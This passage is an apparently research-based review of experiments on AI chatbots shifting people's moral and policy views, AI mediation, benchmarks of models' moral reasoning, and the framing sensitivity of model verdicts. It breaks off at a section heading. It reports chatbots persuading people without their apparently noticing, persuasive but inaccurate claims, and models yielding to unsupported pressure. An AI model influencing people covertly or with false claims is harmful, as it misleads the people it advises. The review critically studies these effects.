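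In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) compare the ability to deliberate to a muscle that people maintain by using it. They argue that exercising this ability is one of the main benefits of an assembly. A group might therefore produce a better document with AI but be less able to handle the next question without it. The Kirklees raters could not have detected this from the proposals. Organisers could test for it by giving the same residents a new question a few months later, without the assistant, and comparing their work with that of residents who had never used one.

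## Experiments on people who discuss moral questions with AI

In Kirklees, council officers and a researcher rated the residents' proposals, so the trial could not show whether AI had changed how the residents reasoned. Other researchers have recorded people's moral views before and after they talked to a chatbot. A changed answer shows that the AI influenced someone, but a further test is needed to show that her judgement improved. This matters for safeguards because a rule that delays persuasion does a society much less harm than one that delays better reasoning.

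### Two chatbots with opposite principles

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One used deontology, reasoning from moral rules such as a ban on deliberately sacrificing a person. The other used utilitarianism, reasoning from outcomes and aiming for the greatest overall well-being.

The study's 124 participants first answered 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots, assigned at random, and then gave their own final answer. Two weeks after that, they answered the same dilemmas alone again.

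The researchers measured the change with process dissociation, a method they took from the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski. A typical dilemma asks whether to harm one person to prevent greater harm to others. Someone who says yes may care a great deal about consequences or may simply not mind harming people. To separate the two, half of the dilemmas describe similar harms that bring too little benefit to justify them, so that rules and outcomes both favour saying no. The method then calculates two scores:

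- The outcome score is the share of harms a person rejects when the benefit is small, minus the share she rejects when the benefit is large.
- The rule score is the share she rejects when the benefit is large, divided by one minus her outcome score.

Suppose Anna rejects nine of the ten harms with small benefits and five of the ten with large benefits. Her outcome score is 0.9 − 0.5, or 0.4, and her rule score is 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.83. Ben rejects five of each kind, so his outcome score is 0 and his rule score is 0.5. He accepts the harms with large benefits as often as Anna does, but his scores are lower, so he seems to care less than she does about both rules and outcomes.

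In the study, each group moved towards its own chatbot's principles. In the scores below, zero is roughly the average across all three rounds.

| Chatbot | Score | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Rules | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rule-based | Outcomes | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Outcome-based | Rules | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Outcome-based | Outcomes | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

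Psychologists often express such gaps as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Right after the conversations, d was 0.90 on rules and 0.98 on outcomes. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.90 means about 82 per cent of one group scored above the other group's average. Two weeks later, d was 0.53 on rules and 0.73 on outcomes.

Although the study had no group that worked without a chatbot, repeating the dilemmas would not explain why two randomly chosen groups moved in different directions. Where rules and outcomes conflict, both groups can't have moved towards the better answer, so becoming convinced after talking to an AI doesn't by itself show that a person has learned something. Both groups may still have gained, since a person who rarely thinks about consequences could benefit from considering them, and the same is true of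 rules. The scores can't show this, because they measure only how strongly people lean each way, and nobody has established how strong each leaning should be.

Lyu and colleagues think the change lasted because people had internalised the arguments. But some participants may have remembered what the chatbot said about a particular dilemma, since the study used the same 20 dilemmas each time. New dilemmas would have tested whether participants had adopted a principle.

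### Effects on views about new laws

In a second experiment, Lyu and colleagues tested whether the chatbots had effects beyond the dilemmas. They assigned 274 Americans to the rule-based chatbot, the outcome-based chatbot or no chatbot. After the dilemmas, everyone rated 11 policies that a local government might adopt, none of which the chatbots had discussed. Seven-point scales measured their agreement with each policy and their willingness to vote for it.

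The chatbots again shifted people's scores. Compared with people who worked alone, those who used the rule-based chatbot scored higher on rules (d = 0.77) and lower on outcomes (d = 0.75). Those who used the outcome-based chatbot scored higher on outcomes (d = 0.67).

The researchers then estimated how much the score changes caused by the chatbots had affected policy views. They linked the rise in rule scores to less willingness to vote for all 11 policies and to lower agreement with 10 of them. The largest effect, about half a point, was on a policy guaranteeing freedom of choice on abortion. The other policies included firearm restrictions, compulsory vaccination and the torture of terrorists. The researchers found no such effect for the outcome-based chatbot.

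People on the left and right would disagree about most of those policies, so a shift against all of them looks more like caution about change than insight into their merits. The researchers had predicted this. Someone who focuses on rules may feel more responsible for harm a new law causes than for harm the existing law allows. If the same happened in the invented parliament, an adviser that never mentioned fish could make members more reluctant to extend the animal-protection law. An AI adviser can therefore protect existing morality, as critics say safeguards do.

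This result is weaker than the result for the dilemmas because only the first step of the estimate, from chatbot to rule score, is based on random assignment. The second step is based on a correlation. People with higher rule scores also tended to dislike the policies, but they may have had other reasons, such as religion. In their main results, Lyu and colleagues report these indirect effects but not whether the chatbot groups rated the policies differently overall from people who worked alone.

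### Arguing against whatever people already think

In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, each chatbot always argued from the same principles. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) instead used a chatbot whose direction of argument depended on each person's first answer. The 53 participants, recruited at the University of Hong Kong, rated how immoral eight events were on a scale from 1 to 9. In one event, a judge takes a criminal case although he is friends with the defendant. After each rating, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the event again.

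For four of the events, the chatbot argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. For the other four, it chatted about something neutral, such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs.

Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the average rating of events the chatbot had defended fell from 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation and was 6.8 at the follow-up. Only 26 participants had also discussed events that the chatbot argued were worse than they thought. Their average rating of those events rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 at the follow-up. Average ratings barely changed after neutral chats.

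Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues conclude from this that people did not notice the attempt to influence them. The evidence is indirect, because participants could have noticed the attempt and still liked the chatbot just as much, and the researchers don't report asking them whether they noticed.

The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, which makes the size of its effect uncertain, because people who give a high or low rating once tend to give a less extreme one next time even without persuasion. To check for this drift, the researchers separated the neutral-chat events by whether people had first rated them above or below 5. These ratings did not change reliably right after the chat, so drift does not explain the immediate effect. Over the next two weeks, however, the high ratings in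 the comparison group also fell, so some of the apparent lasting effect may be drift. The average for all neutral-chat events could stay flat despite drift, because falling high ratings and rising low ones cancel out.

The paper's effect sizes also need careful reading, because its abstract gives 2.069 as the largest d at follow-up, while the main text gives 2.269 for the shift towards strictness. The abstract also says the effect grew stronger over two weeks, but the researchers found no significant difference between ratings right after the conversation and those at follow-up. The raw changes are easier to interpret. In the immediate ratings, the shifts were about half a point towards leniency and one and a quarter points towards strictness.

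The researchers instructed the chatbot to make people's ratings "more justified and more reflective", and to stress mitigating factors to people who had judged harshly and serious consequences to people who had judged leniently. That could help someone who had overlooked those considerations, but the researchers measured only the ratings, which don't show whether a participant who came to excuse the judge had thought of a relevant fact about small courts or had gone along with a polite chatbot.

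*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI challenged the moral judgments of 130 younger and older people in Japan. Participants considered two dilemmas in which a runaway trolley will kill five people. In one, they could pull a switch to divert it towards one person. In the other, they could push a man off a footbridge to stop it. Each participant rated the sacrifice from definitely inappropriate to definitely appropriate, read aloud a GPT-4o argument for the opposite answer, and then rated the sacrifice again.

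About 32 per cent of participants changed sides on the switch dilemma and 37 per cent on the footbridge dilemma. The scale had no midpoint, so moving one step, from "somewhat inappropriate" to "somewhat appropriate", counted as changing sides. The study had no group that reconsidered without an argument or read one written by a human, so the figures don't show how much the AI added.

People aged 65 or over changed sides more often than people aged 19 to 28, both on the switch dilemma (39 per cent against 23 per cent) and on the footbridge dilemma (41 per cent against 32 per cent). The overall age difference was only marginally significant. On the footbridge dilemma, older people who changed sides scored lower on nearly all the cognitive tests than those who did not. Age is also hard to separate from familiarity with AI, because 84 per cent of the younger group had used a chatbot before, compared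 with 12 per cent of the older group.

Trust in AI did not predict who changed their answer. People were more likely to change it if they had found the dilemma difficult and, in the switch dilemma, if they had felt less confident. They may have sensibly revised weakly held views in response to good arguments, but the same pattern would appear if they had tired of a hard question and let the AI settle it.

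### Reasons, bare advice and the number of claims

If people were weighing the AI's reasons, advice without reasons should influence them much less. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) tested this with a similar choice between one life and five. Participants read advice for or against the sacrifice, with or without an argument, from either ChatGPT or an unnamed moral adviser. The advice affected their judgements even when it came with no argument.

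Reasons may also persuade people partly by making an adviser seem authoritative. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) reports that an AI's justifications led people to see it as unbiased and knowledgeable about ethics. If so, asking an AI for its reasons helps people think only when they examine those reasons.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of persuasion, gives more grounds for concern. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In most of them, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader and rated it again. They were not told whether the persuader was human or AI.

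In the first two experiments, AI moved opinions by about 14 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points, although they had chosen the topics and prepared for them. Professional fundraisers moved them by 6.9 points. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the different groups of human persuaders.

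The AI's advantage seems to come largely from how much it writes. It replied almost at once with nearly 300 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The limited AI also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from 37. Across all the groups of persuaders, the number of such claims correlated closely with how much people changed their views.

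Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated as accurate ones with persuasion and with people's sense of having learned a lot. Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up. These results support Dai's worry that an AI can find convincing but wrong arguments. They also mean that researchers can't measure learning by asking people how much they learned.

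The committee could limit the length of AI briefs and have someone check every factual claim. Both rules would apply equally to briefs for and against the fish bill, and neither would require a six-month wait. But the experiment capped speed and length together, so it doesn't show which mattered more. Speed should matter less for a written brief, which members can read at their own pace.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months after a policy conversation. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable. A six-month wait might therefore let much of a single conversation's effect fade, provided members did not keep consulting the AI. But people also forget sound arguments, so a view that faded was not necessarily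 mistaken. Members could also reread a written brief on the day of the vote.

These results weaken one step in Bentham's Bulldog's case for handoff. He expects people to ignore moral advice they dislike, but many participants moved towards positions they had opposed. AI also persuaded people to act in the last experiment, where participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to AI gave about 21 pence more than those who had chatted about something neutral, while professional fundraisers raised donations by about 7 pence. Giving up part of a £1 bonus is much easier than giving up meat, and about four and a half months later there was no detectable effect on a new donation decision. Still, if people are this open to AI advice, a human veto may block fewer corrections than Bentham's Bulldog predicts, but it also gives less protection against bad advice.

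### Mediation and the correction of mistakes

Critics of safeguards have better evidence from experiments in which AI mediates between people or corrects their factual errors. The best-known mediator is the Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues present in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They tested it in Britain in April and May 2023, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), so it used much older models than today's.

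The researchers put people in groups of up to five and gave them a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question took about 15 minutes:

1. Each member wrote an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. One language model drafted many statements that the group might accept.
3. A second model predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule combined the predictions to choose the best ones.
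4. Members ranked the statements they received, then criticised the winner.
5. The system revised the statement, and members chose between the old and new versions.

The project's 5,734 participants tended to prefer the AI's statements to ones that human mediators wrote, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. The preference was moderate, at just over 56 per cent according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). Groups were less divided after the process, whereas people who only read each other's opinions did not move closer together.

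*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI mediator's first statements weighted minority views in proportion to how many people held them. The statements revised after the round of criticism gave those views more than proportional weight. Such a mediator can therefore help an unpopular view to be heard, if someone in the group already holds it.

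On some topics, separate groups moved in the same direction. Some arguments may have persuaded people in several groups, since one would expect less of a common pattern if members had only compromised with each other. A shared bias in the AI's statements could also have moved the groups the same way, but the researchers found no link between such bias and changes of opinion.

Less division isn't necessarily progress, though. If one member thinks salmon deserve the same protection as hens and four think fish feel nothing, they might agree on slightly larger tanks. That could be a fair compromise and still rest on a false belief about fish. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the original system combined opinions without judging their quality. Members also never spoke to each other directly, so they couldn't question one another. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Volpe's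 related objection that a system that optimises for consensus may conflict with the aims of deliberation.

*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. If sceptics stayed away from an assembly for this reason, its results would overrepresent the views of people who trust AI.

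Correcting factual errors gives a clearer test of improvement, because researchers can check the answers. Suppose a member opposes the fish bill because she believes farms already stun every fish before slaughter. If that is false and an AI shows her the inspection records, she has learned something relevant, whichever way she then votes. Hackenburg and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) in which conversations with AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months. They also cite a 2026 paper by Costello and others, which found that language models can persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. The value of dialogue with AI therefore depends on the system's purpose and on whether anyone checks the system.

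In another experiment they cite, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) found that conversational AI increased political knowledge about as much as searching the internet. If the same is true of moral questions, people in an AI-free zone that still allowed ordinary research would lose little factual knowledge. The loss would be larger for someone who lacked the time or skill to search, or who needed an argument that nobody had yet published.

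*When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) comes closer to measuring reasoning itself. The study placed an AI teammate in discussion groups and scored how well the human members supported or qualified their moral claims. The average score was 0.86 with a supportive AI and 0.76 without AI. An AI that took a contrary position made almost no difference (0.77).

This is some evidence that AI can improve how people argue. A high score means that people gave reasons or qualified their claims, but the reasons could still be bad or borrowed from the AI. The result for the contrary AI is a reason for caution about pluralism requirements, since adding an opponent to a discussion does not guarantee better reasoning. The committee's second brief may need to do more than disagree with the first.

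### Reasoning without the AI afterwards

Chwalisz and colleagues compare the ability to deliberate to a muscle, and moral judgement may likewise weaken if people leave it to AI. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) calls this moral deskilling and finds that writing about it consists mainly of conceptual arguments and reviews. The arguments are plausible, but they don't show how quickly moral judgement would decline or whether better advice would make up for the loss.

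The experiments by Lyu, Teng and Hackenburg all included later answers that people gave without the chatbot. Those answers show how much of the change in opinion lasted, but not whether people had become better or worse at working out an answer for themselves.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested how well debaters argued after practising with AI. 43 of the debaters spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them talk to the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. When they then argued without the tool, they made 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by about one point, which could easily be chance.

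So people can pick up an AI's habits and use them unaided, at least in a skill they already have. But the debaters were studying the AI to beat it, which is very different from accepting its answers. A committee could encourage the same kind of use by asking members to write their own objections before they see the AI's. A session without AI would then let them practise what they had learned.

### How to tell improvement from influence

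Researchers can test for better reasoning without first deciding whether fish deserve legal protection. The measures proposed below are for an experiment of this kind that uses the fish bill.

| Measure | What participants would do | Why it isn't enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Take a test on fish biology and farming, with as many facts that help one side as the other | Someone can know the facts and weigh them badly |
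| Consistency | Judge pairs of cases that differ only in ways they have said don't matter | Ending protection for hens is as consistent as extending it to salmon |
| Stability | Hear the best argument against their new view, then answer again | Stubborn people are stable too |
| Telling good arguments from bad | Find deliberate errors in arguments for both sides | Examiners may miss errors that they make themselves |
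| Transfer | Work through a new moral question months later, without AI | Better arguments can still lead to a wrong conclusion |

The consistency test should use each participant's own standards. If a participant says that an animal's species matters in itself, she can treat hens and salmon differently without being inconsistent. If she says that only the capacity to suffer matters, she should explain why she gives different answers for the two animals when the evidence that they suffer is equal.

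For groups, Tessler and colleagues mention two measures from research on deliberation: how often people give reasons, and intersubjective consistency, which is roughly whether people with the same concerns reach similar conclusions. If five members agree on how much fish welfare and rural jobs matter but vote in unrelated ways, some of them have probably not connected their votes to their reasons.

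Testing whether people's views are stable requires an experiment that varies the order of arguments. Suppose half of the participants hear the AI's best case for the bill and then its best case against it, and the other half hear them in reverse. If 58 per cent of the first group and 59 per cent of the second supported the bill at the end, order would make little difference, so people would probably not just be following the last argument they heard. If support were 40 per cent in the first group and 72 per cent in the second, most of the change would depend on which argument came last.

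None of the experiments by Lyu, Teng, Tamura or Hackenburg had the same person hear AI argue both sides of one question. They therefore can't show whether a second AI brief would correct the influence of the first, as the committee's pluralism requirement assumes.

Researchers can distinguish stable views from stubborn ones by presenting both sound and flawed objections. If support for the bill falls by 20 points after a sound objection but by only 2 after one that misquotes a study, participants are responding to the quality of the objections. If it falls by 20 points after either, they are easily swayed, and if it falls by 1 after either, they are ignoring the objections. To avoid disputes about ethics, the flaws should be recognisable to people on both sides, such as a misquoted figure or a conclusion that does not follow. Tamura and colleagues describe a suggestion by Landes and others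 that people look for obvious errors in an AI's moral reasoning and otherwise accept it as good enough. If that is right, subtler errors would make a better test.

Participants who had been manipulated would probably fail at least one of the tests, but a group that did well on all of them could still share the blind spots of its time. The tests are therefore better for detecting manipulation than for proving moral progress.

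A full trial for the fish bill could compare five groups, each with the same amount of time:

- people who use only ordinary research;
- people whose AI argues for the bill;
- people whose AI argues against it;
- people whose AI presents both sides;
- people whose AI only checks facts.

The groups with one-sided AI would show how easily opinions move. If the fact-checking or two-sided AI improved accuracy and error-finding more than ordinary research did, and people kept the gains when they no longer had the AI, the critics would have evidence that a ban deprives a society of better reasoning. If opinions moved but the other measures did not, the case for delay would be stronger. Each group would need about 390 people, roughly seven times as many as Teng and colleagues tested altogether, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point difference in support between two groups.

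## Tests of AI models' own moral reasoning

A society loses less by adopting safeguards if the AI systems they restrain reason about morality no better than people do. A mediocre adviser can still supply a useful argument, but the case for handoff depends on AI systems being better moral judges than people. Developers have released stronger models than the ones used in published tests of this. A comparison from June 2026 used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and other researchers used models from 2024 and 2025.

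### Comparisons with the public and with philosophers

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) cites research in which people rated a model's advice on real dilemmas higher than advice from professional ethicists. These ratings measure how good the advice seemed, and the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues give reason to distrust that impression.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) divided moral competence into five tasks: noticing the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, explaining why they matter, reaching an overall judgement, and recognising what further information would help. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and members of the public answered questions about 12 published cases. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the public on any task, even though the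 researchers had picked the best human answer to each case. GPT-4o did significantly better on four of the five tasks. It had an estimated chance of about 58 per cent of beating a human answer at noticing relevant features.

Published cases are easier for a model because their writers have already left out most of the irrelevant details. Kilov and colleagues therefore wrote 12 new cases that buried the relevant features among irrelevant ones. Several models did significantly worse than people at picking out the relevant features. This is a problem for the critics, because they most want AI to correct the moral errors that nobody has pointed out. The committee's staff asked their AI system about fish, but it might never have mentioned fish if they had asked it to draft a bill on harbour fees.

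For *MoReBench* (2025), 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote criteria for what good reasoning about each of 1,000 dilemmas should include or avoid. An AI marker checked models' reasoning against these criteria. GPT-5 met 85 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 52 per cent of those about weighing conflicting considerations.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that this benchmark underrates the models. They asked models to write lists of criteria, as the philosophers had done. Lists by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 84 to 89 per cent of the philosophers' criteria, while the same models' ordinary answers scored 68 to 72 per cent. They also found that 44 per cent of the philosophers' criteria were narrower than the benchmark's instructions allowed. Rewriting those criteria raised the average score for ordinary answers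 from 71 to 89.

These results are good evidence that models know which considerations are relevant to a dilemma, but weaker evidence that they weigh them well. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81 per cent of the philosophers' points in its lists, but its ordinary answers scored 54. GPT-5.4 also decided which criteria needed rewriting, and another AI model checked its changes. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that without human answers to the same dilemmas, nobody can tell whether the models score above or below human level.

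### From values to particular actions

Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, tested whether models could serve as artificial moral assistants, which help people deliberate without deciding for them. On their account, such an assistant must reason in two steps:

1. It turns an abstract value, such as loyalty, into a rule for the particular situation.
2. It works out whether the likely consequences of each possible action satisfy that rule or break it.

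In one case, a doctor considers helping a terminally ill patient die. The value of sanctity yields the rule that he should uphold the sanctity of life, and helping the patient die would break that rule. The value of care might yield a different rule, and the doctor would still have to choose between the two rules.

Galatolo and colleagues tested 18 open models, which anyone can download, on judging moral reasoning written by OpenAI's models and on producing their own. Overall scores, out of 100, ranged from 24.5 for the smallest Llama model to 62.2 for Qwen 2.5-32B. Qwen's own reasoning passed 97 per cent of the time when it applied a rule but only 70 per cent of the time when it had to derive one. Those pass rates are rough because the AI marker that produced them was right in only 75 per cent of test cases. The researchers also left out closed models such as GPT-4o and models built to reason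 at length, so the scores are weak evidence about the leading systems of 2026.

The benchmark takes the starting values as given, so a model could get full marks without evaluating whether any of them is mistaken. Such a model would still be useful for helping people live up to values they already hold, as the argument about hens and salmon does.

### The same quarrel told differently

A reliable judge should reach the same verdict on the same facts, however someone presents them. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tests whether models do this, using 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5 judged whether the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one was at fault. Another model then rewrote the posts while keeping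 the underlying conflict, and the four models judged them again. A separate test on 100 of the original posts kept the posts unchanged and varied the instructions.

| What the researchers changed | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (share of posts on which three repeats did not all agree) | 8.3% |
| One sentence or an irrelevant detail, such as the weather | 7.5% |
| Hints about who was to blame, such as "everyone says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
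| Retold in the first person without the forum's slang | 21.3% |
| Retold in the third person | 27.3% |
| Explanation first, then the verdict | 22.8% |
| Same instructions, moved to the system message that sets up the model | 22.5% |
| No instructions, only the story | 55.0% |

Changing a detail made little more difference than asking the same question again. Retelling the story mattered more, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that models treat how a story is told as evidence about the people involved. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, which made her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one. In a rewritten version, he ended by saying he didn't think he had done anything wrong, instead of asking whether he had, and three models switched to blaming him.

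The change of narrator explains only part of the effect. The original posts were already in the first person, so rewriting them in the first person mostly removed the forum's slang and customary wording, yet a fifth of the verdicts still changed. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva admit that retelling can also make an act sound more or less deliberate. A careful human judge might respond to that too.

The models' verdicts varied with the format of the question. When the models had to choose a label before explaining it, they blamed the narrator in 38 per cent of cases. With no instructions, they mostly offered support and practical advice, blamed the narrator in 9 per cent of cases and gave no verdict in 21 per cent. The 55 per cent in the table is less certain than the other figures because an AI classifier inferred the verdicts from free text. Two people who did the same task agreed on only 66 per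 cent of the answers.

Models that reason at length before answering, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, still changed about 19 per cent of their verdicts in similar tests. Verdicts changed most often in the hardest cases. Across the rewritten posts, verdicts that no one was at fault changed 54 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for verdicts that blamed the other person.

People's moral judgments are unsteady too. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, cite experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so. They added short, irrelevant stories before moral questions and found that unpleasant ones made models more likely to break moral rules. The most striking result came from the small model Llama 3.2 3B, whose probability of choosing the right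 action in easy cases fell by over 30 per cent on average. Pleasant and neutral stories also lowered that model's performance, so the extra text itself caused part of the drop. GPT-4.1 showed no statistically significant change on two of the three sets of questions. Neither study tested people on the same material, so neither can show whether models' judgments are steadier than people's.

The committee's staff could reduce the problem by asking for the fish brief three times, describing the issue once as a fish farmer would, once as an animal-welfare group would, and once neutrally. If the AI's conclusion changed, members would know not to rely on it, though they could still consider the AI's arguments.

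### Pressure towards the better and the worse answer

An adviser should change its mind when someone gives it a good reason, but not merely because someone claims that many people disagree. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, put 1,000 factual and 2,000 moral questions, each with two possible answers, to nine models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. They then repeated the questions with a note claiming, without giving reasons, that experts or most respondents favoured one answer. The moral questions came from ETHICS, an older benchmark that labels one answer to each question as right.

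On factual questions, strongly worded notes led the models to correct 40 per cent of their wrong answers and to change 32 per cent of their right answers to wrong ones. On moral questions, both rates were about 37 per cent. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models cannot distinguish helpful moral pressure from harmful pressure.

That conclusion goes further than the data allow. Before any pressure, the models' answers to the moral questions matched the labels only 50.3 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. A model whose answers are unrelated to the labels will yield about equally in both directions, however it responds to pressure. Kim and Flanigan repeated the analysis on questions where at least seven of the nine models gave the same answer, but their counts imply that even these answers matched the labels only 51 per cent of the time. The models may have agreed with one another but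 not with the labels because they misunderstood the two-option format or tended to choose the same letter.

The experiment is better evidence of how far an unsupported claim can move a model. Under strong pressure, GPT-4o changed 13 per cent of its correct moral answers, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini changed 68 per cent. Asking the models to reason briefly before answering made them yield more often, about 51 per cent of the time, whether the pressure was towards a right or a wrong answer. An instruction not to conform to outside opinion cut this to about 17 per cent, again in both directions. The committee could use such an instruction to stop a lobbyist from swaying the AI with an unsupported claim about expert opinion, but the AI might then also ignore an expert who was right.

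### Why moral answers are hard to check

A mathematician who doubts an AI's proof can check it line by line, or have a computer program do it, even if she could never have found the proof herself. Programmers can run an AI's code to see whether it works. Moral arguments allow only part of this kind of checking, as a short version of the case for salmon illustrates:

1. Parliament protects hens because they can suffer.
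2. Salmon can suffer.
3. No other difference between hens and salmon justifies treating them differently.
4. Parliament should therefore protect salmon.

Anyone can check that the conclusion follows from the premises. Parliament's records can settle the first premise, and biologists can investigate the second. But the third is a moral claim, and a member who dislikes the conclusion can reject that premise without making an error that anyone could show her.

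The same difficulty affects training. A developer can automatically reward a model for correct answers in mathematics, but rewarding good moral reasoning requires someone to judge what is good. This again raises Dai's worry that models will learn to persuade the people who rate them.

Shulman's plan depends on skill in checkable subjects carrying over to ethics. The results of *MoReBench* are discouraging, because moral reasoning scores across 14 models had almost no correlation with scores in mathematics, coding or general knowledge. But the sample is small, and the marker gave credit only for written steps, so larger models may have lost marks by writing less. Shulman would also compare different rules for forming beliefs, which *MoReBench* did not do.

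### Substitutes for a proof

Expert ratings are the most direct substitute, and experts can assess reasoning without deciding which answer is right. When experts wrote essays for opposite conclusions on 30 of the *MoReBench* dilemmas, the best essays on each side scored almost the same. But experts can only reward considerations that they recognise as relevant, and 83 per cent of these experts came from the United States, Britain or Canada. In a sample of 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar found more than twice as many points that only the models listed as points that only the philosophers listed. The largest group of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom and how to frame the problem. Some of the extra points may be useful and others padding, but a model scored against the philosophers' lists gets no credit for either.

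Researchers can test a model's consistency without agreeing on any moral question, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva did with their rewritten posts. But a model can be consistently wrong. One that always found the narrator blameless would have passed all their tests, and one that always defended current law on fish would never contradict itself.

Another possible test is whether a model can rediscover past moral insights. Researchers could train a model only on texts written before 1650 and see whether it concluded that slavery was wrong. They would have far less training text than today's models use, and would have to check that the model wasn't just repeating an objection from one of those texts. Scoring the results would be even harder. If the model made 40 unconventional moral proposals and people later accepted six, nobody could say whether the other 34 were mistakes or insights that people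 still haven't accepted. A good result would be encouraging, but it would show only that a model can reach the moral views people hold today, not that it can improve on them.

### What Anthropic aims for and what researchers have measured

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes the values and character the company wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic wants Claude to approach moral questions as rigorously and humbly as it would open questions of fact, to divide its confidence among moral views instead of adopting one fixed theory, and to adjust principles and intuitions in light of each other. The company also hopes that if Claude comes to understand ethics better than people do, it will use legitimate argument to help them understand it better too.

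Under the constitution, Claude may reach unconventional conclusions about ethics but should normally act in conventional ways. If a conclusion seriously conflicts with widely shared values, Claude should take that as a strong sign that its reasoning has gone wrong. This caution would do little harm in the case of the fish bill, because the argument extends a concern that parliament already has for hens. It would do more harm if a widely shared value were itself mistaken. The caution is reasonable while nobody can reliably tell a moral insight from a persuasive error, but Anthropic would need to revisit it if better tests became available.

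The constitution is evidence only of how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* cites two studies in which models' stated moral positions differed from the decisions they made. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 23 per cent of its verdicts when they had the posts retold, but that model came out before the constitution. Zhu and Lazar tested Claude Opus 4.6, which came out afterwards, but mainly on whether it could identify relevant considerations, not whether it would revise a moral view for good reasons.

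Researchers could test that aim by presenting Claude with sound and flawed objections to its view on fish, each worded in several ways. Later, without mentioning ethics, they could give it a practical task that raised the same issue, such as planning a fish farm. Anthropic would have evidence of success if Claude changed its view only in response to the sound objections and its plan for the farm reflected the change.

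## Simulations and usage data on the narrowing of views

Critics say that safeguards would freeze a society's present morality. Some researchers fear that unrestricted AI use would freeze it instead, because AI systems learn from the same people they advise. The process would work as a loop:

1. A developer trains a model on what people write and which answers they prefer, so the model picks up their common moral views.
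2. Many people ask the model for advice, and some of them adopt its answers.
3. Those people then write, talk and rate answers in ways that reflect the model's views.
4. The developer trains the next model on this material and treats it as fresh evidence of what people think.

Suppose most people think fish need less protection than hens. An unsure shopper gets this opinion from a model trained on their opinions and repeats it online. The next model's training data then contains slightly more support for that opinion, although nobody has learned anything new about fish.

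*The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) distinguishes this loop from model collapse, in which models trained on machine-written text gradually lose information about the original human data. Developers can fight model collapse by filtering out machine-written text, but that would not stop the loop, because people themselves would be repeating the AI's views. The paper calls the long-run consequences "genuinely unknown".

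### Counting the same opinion twice

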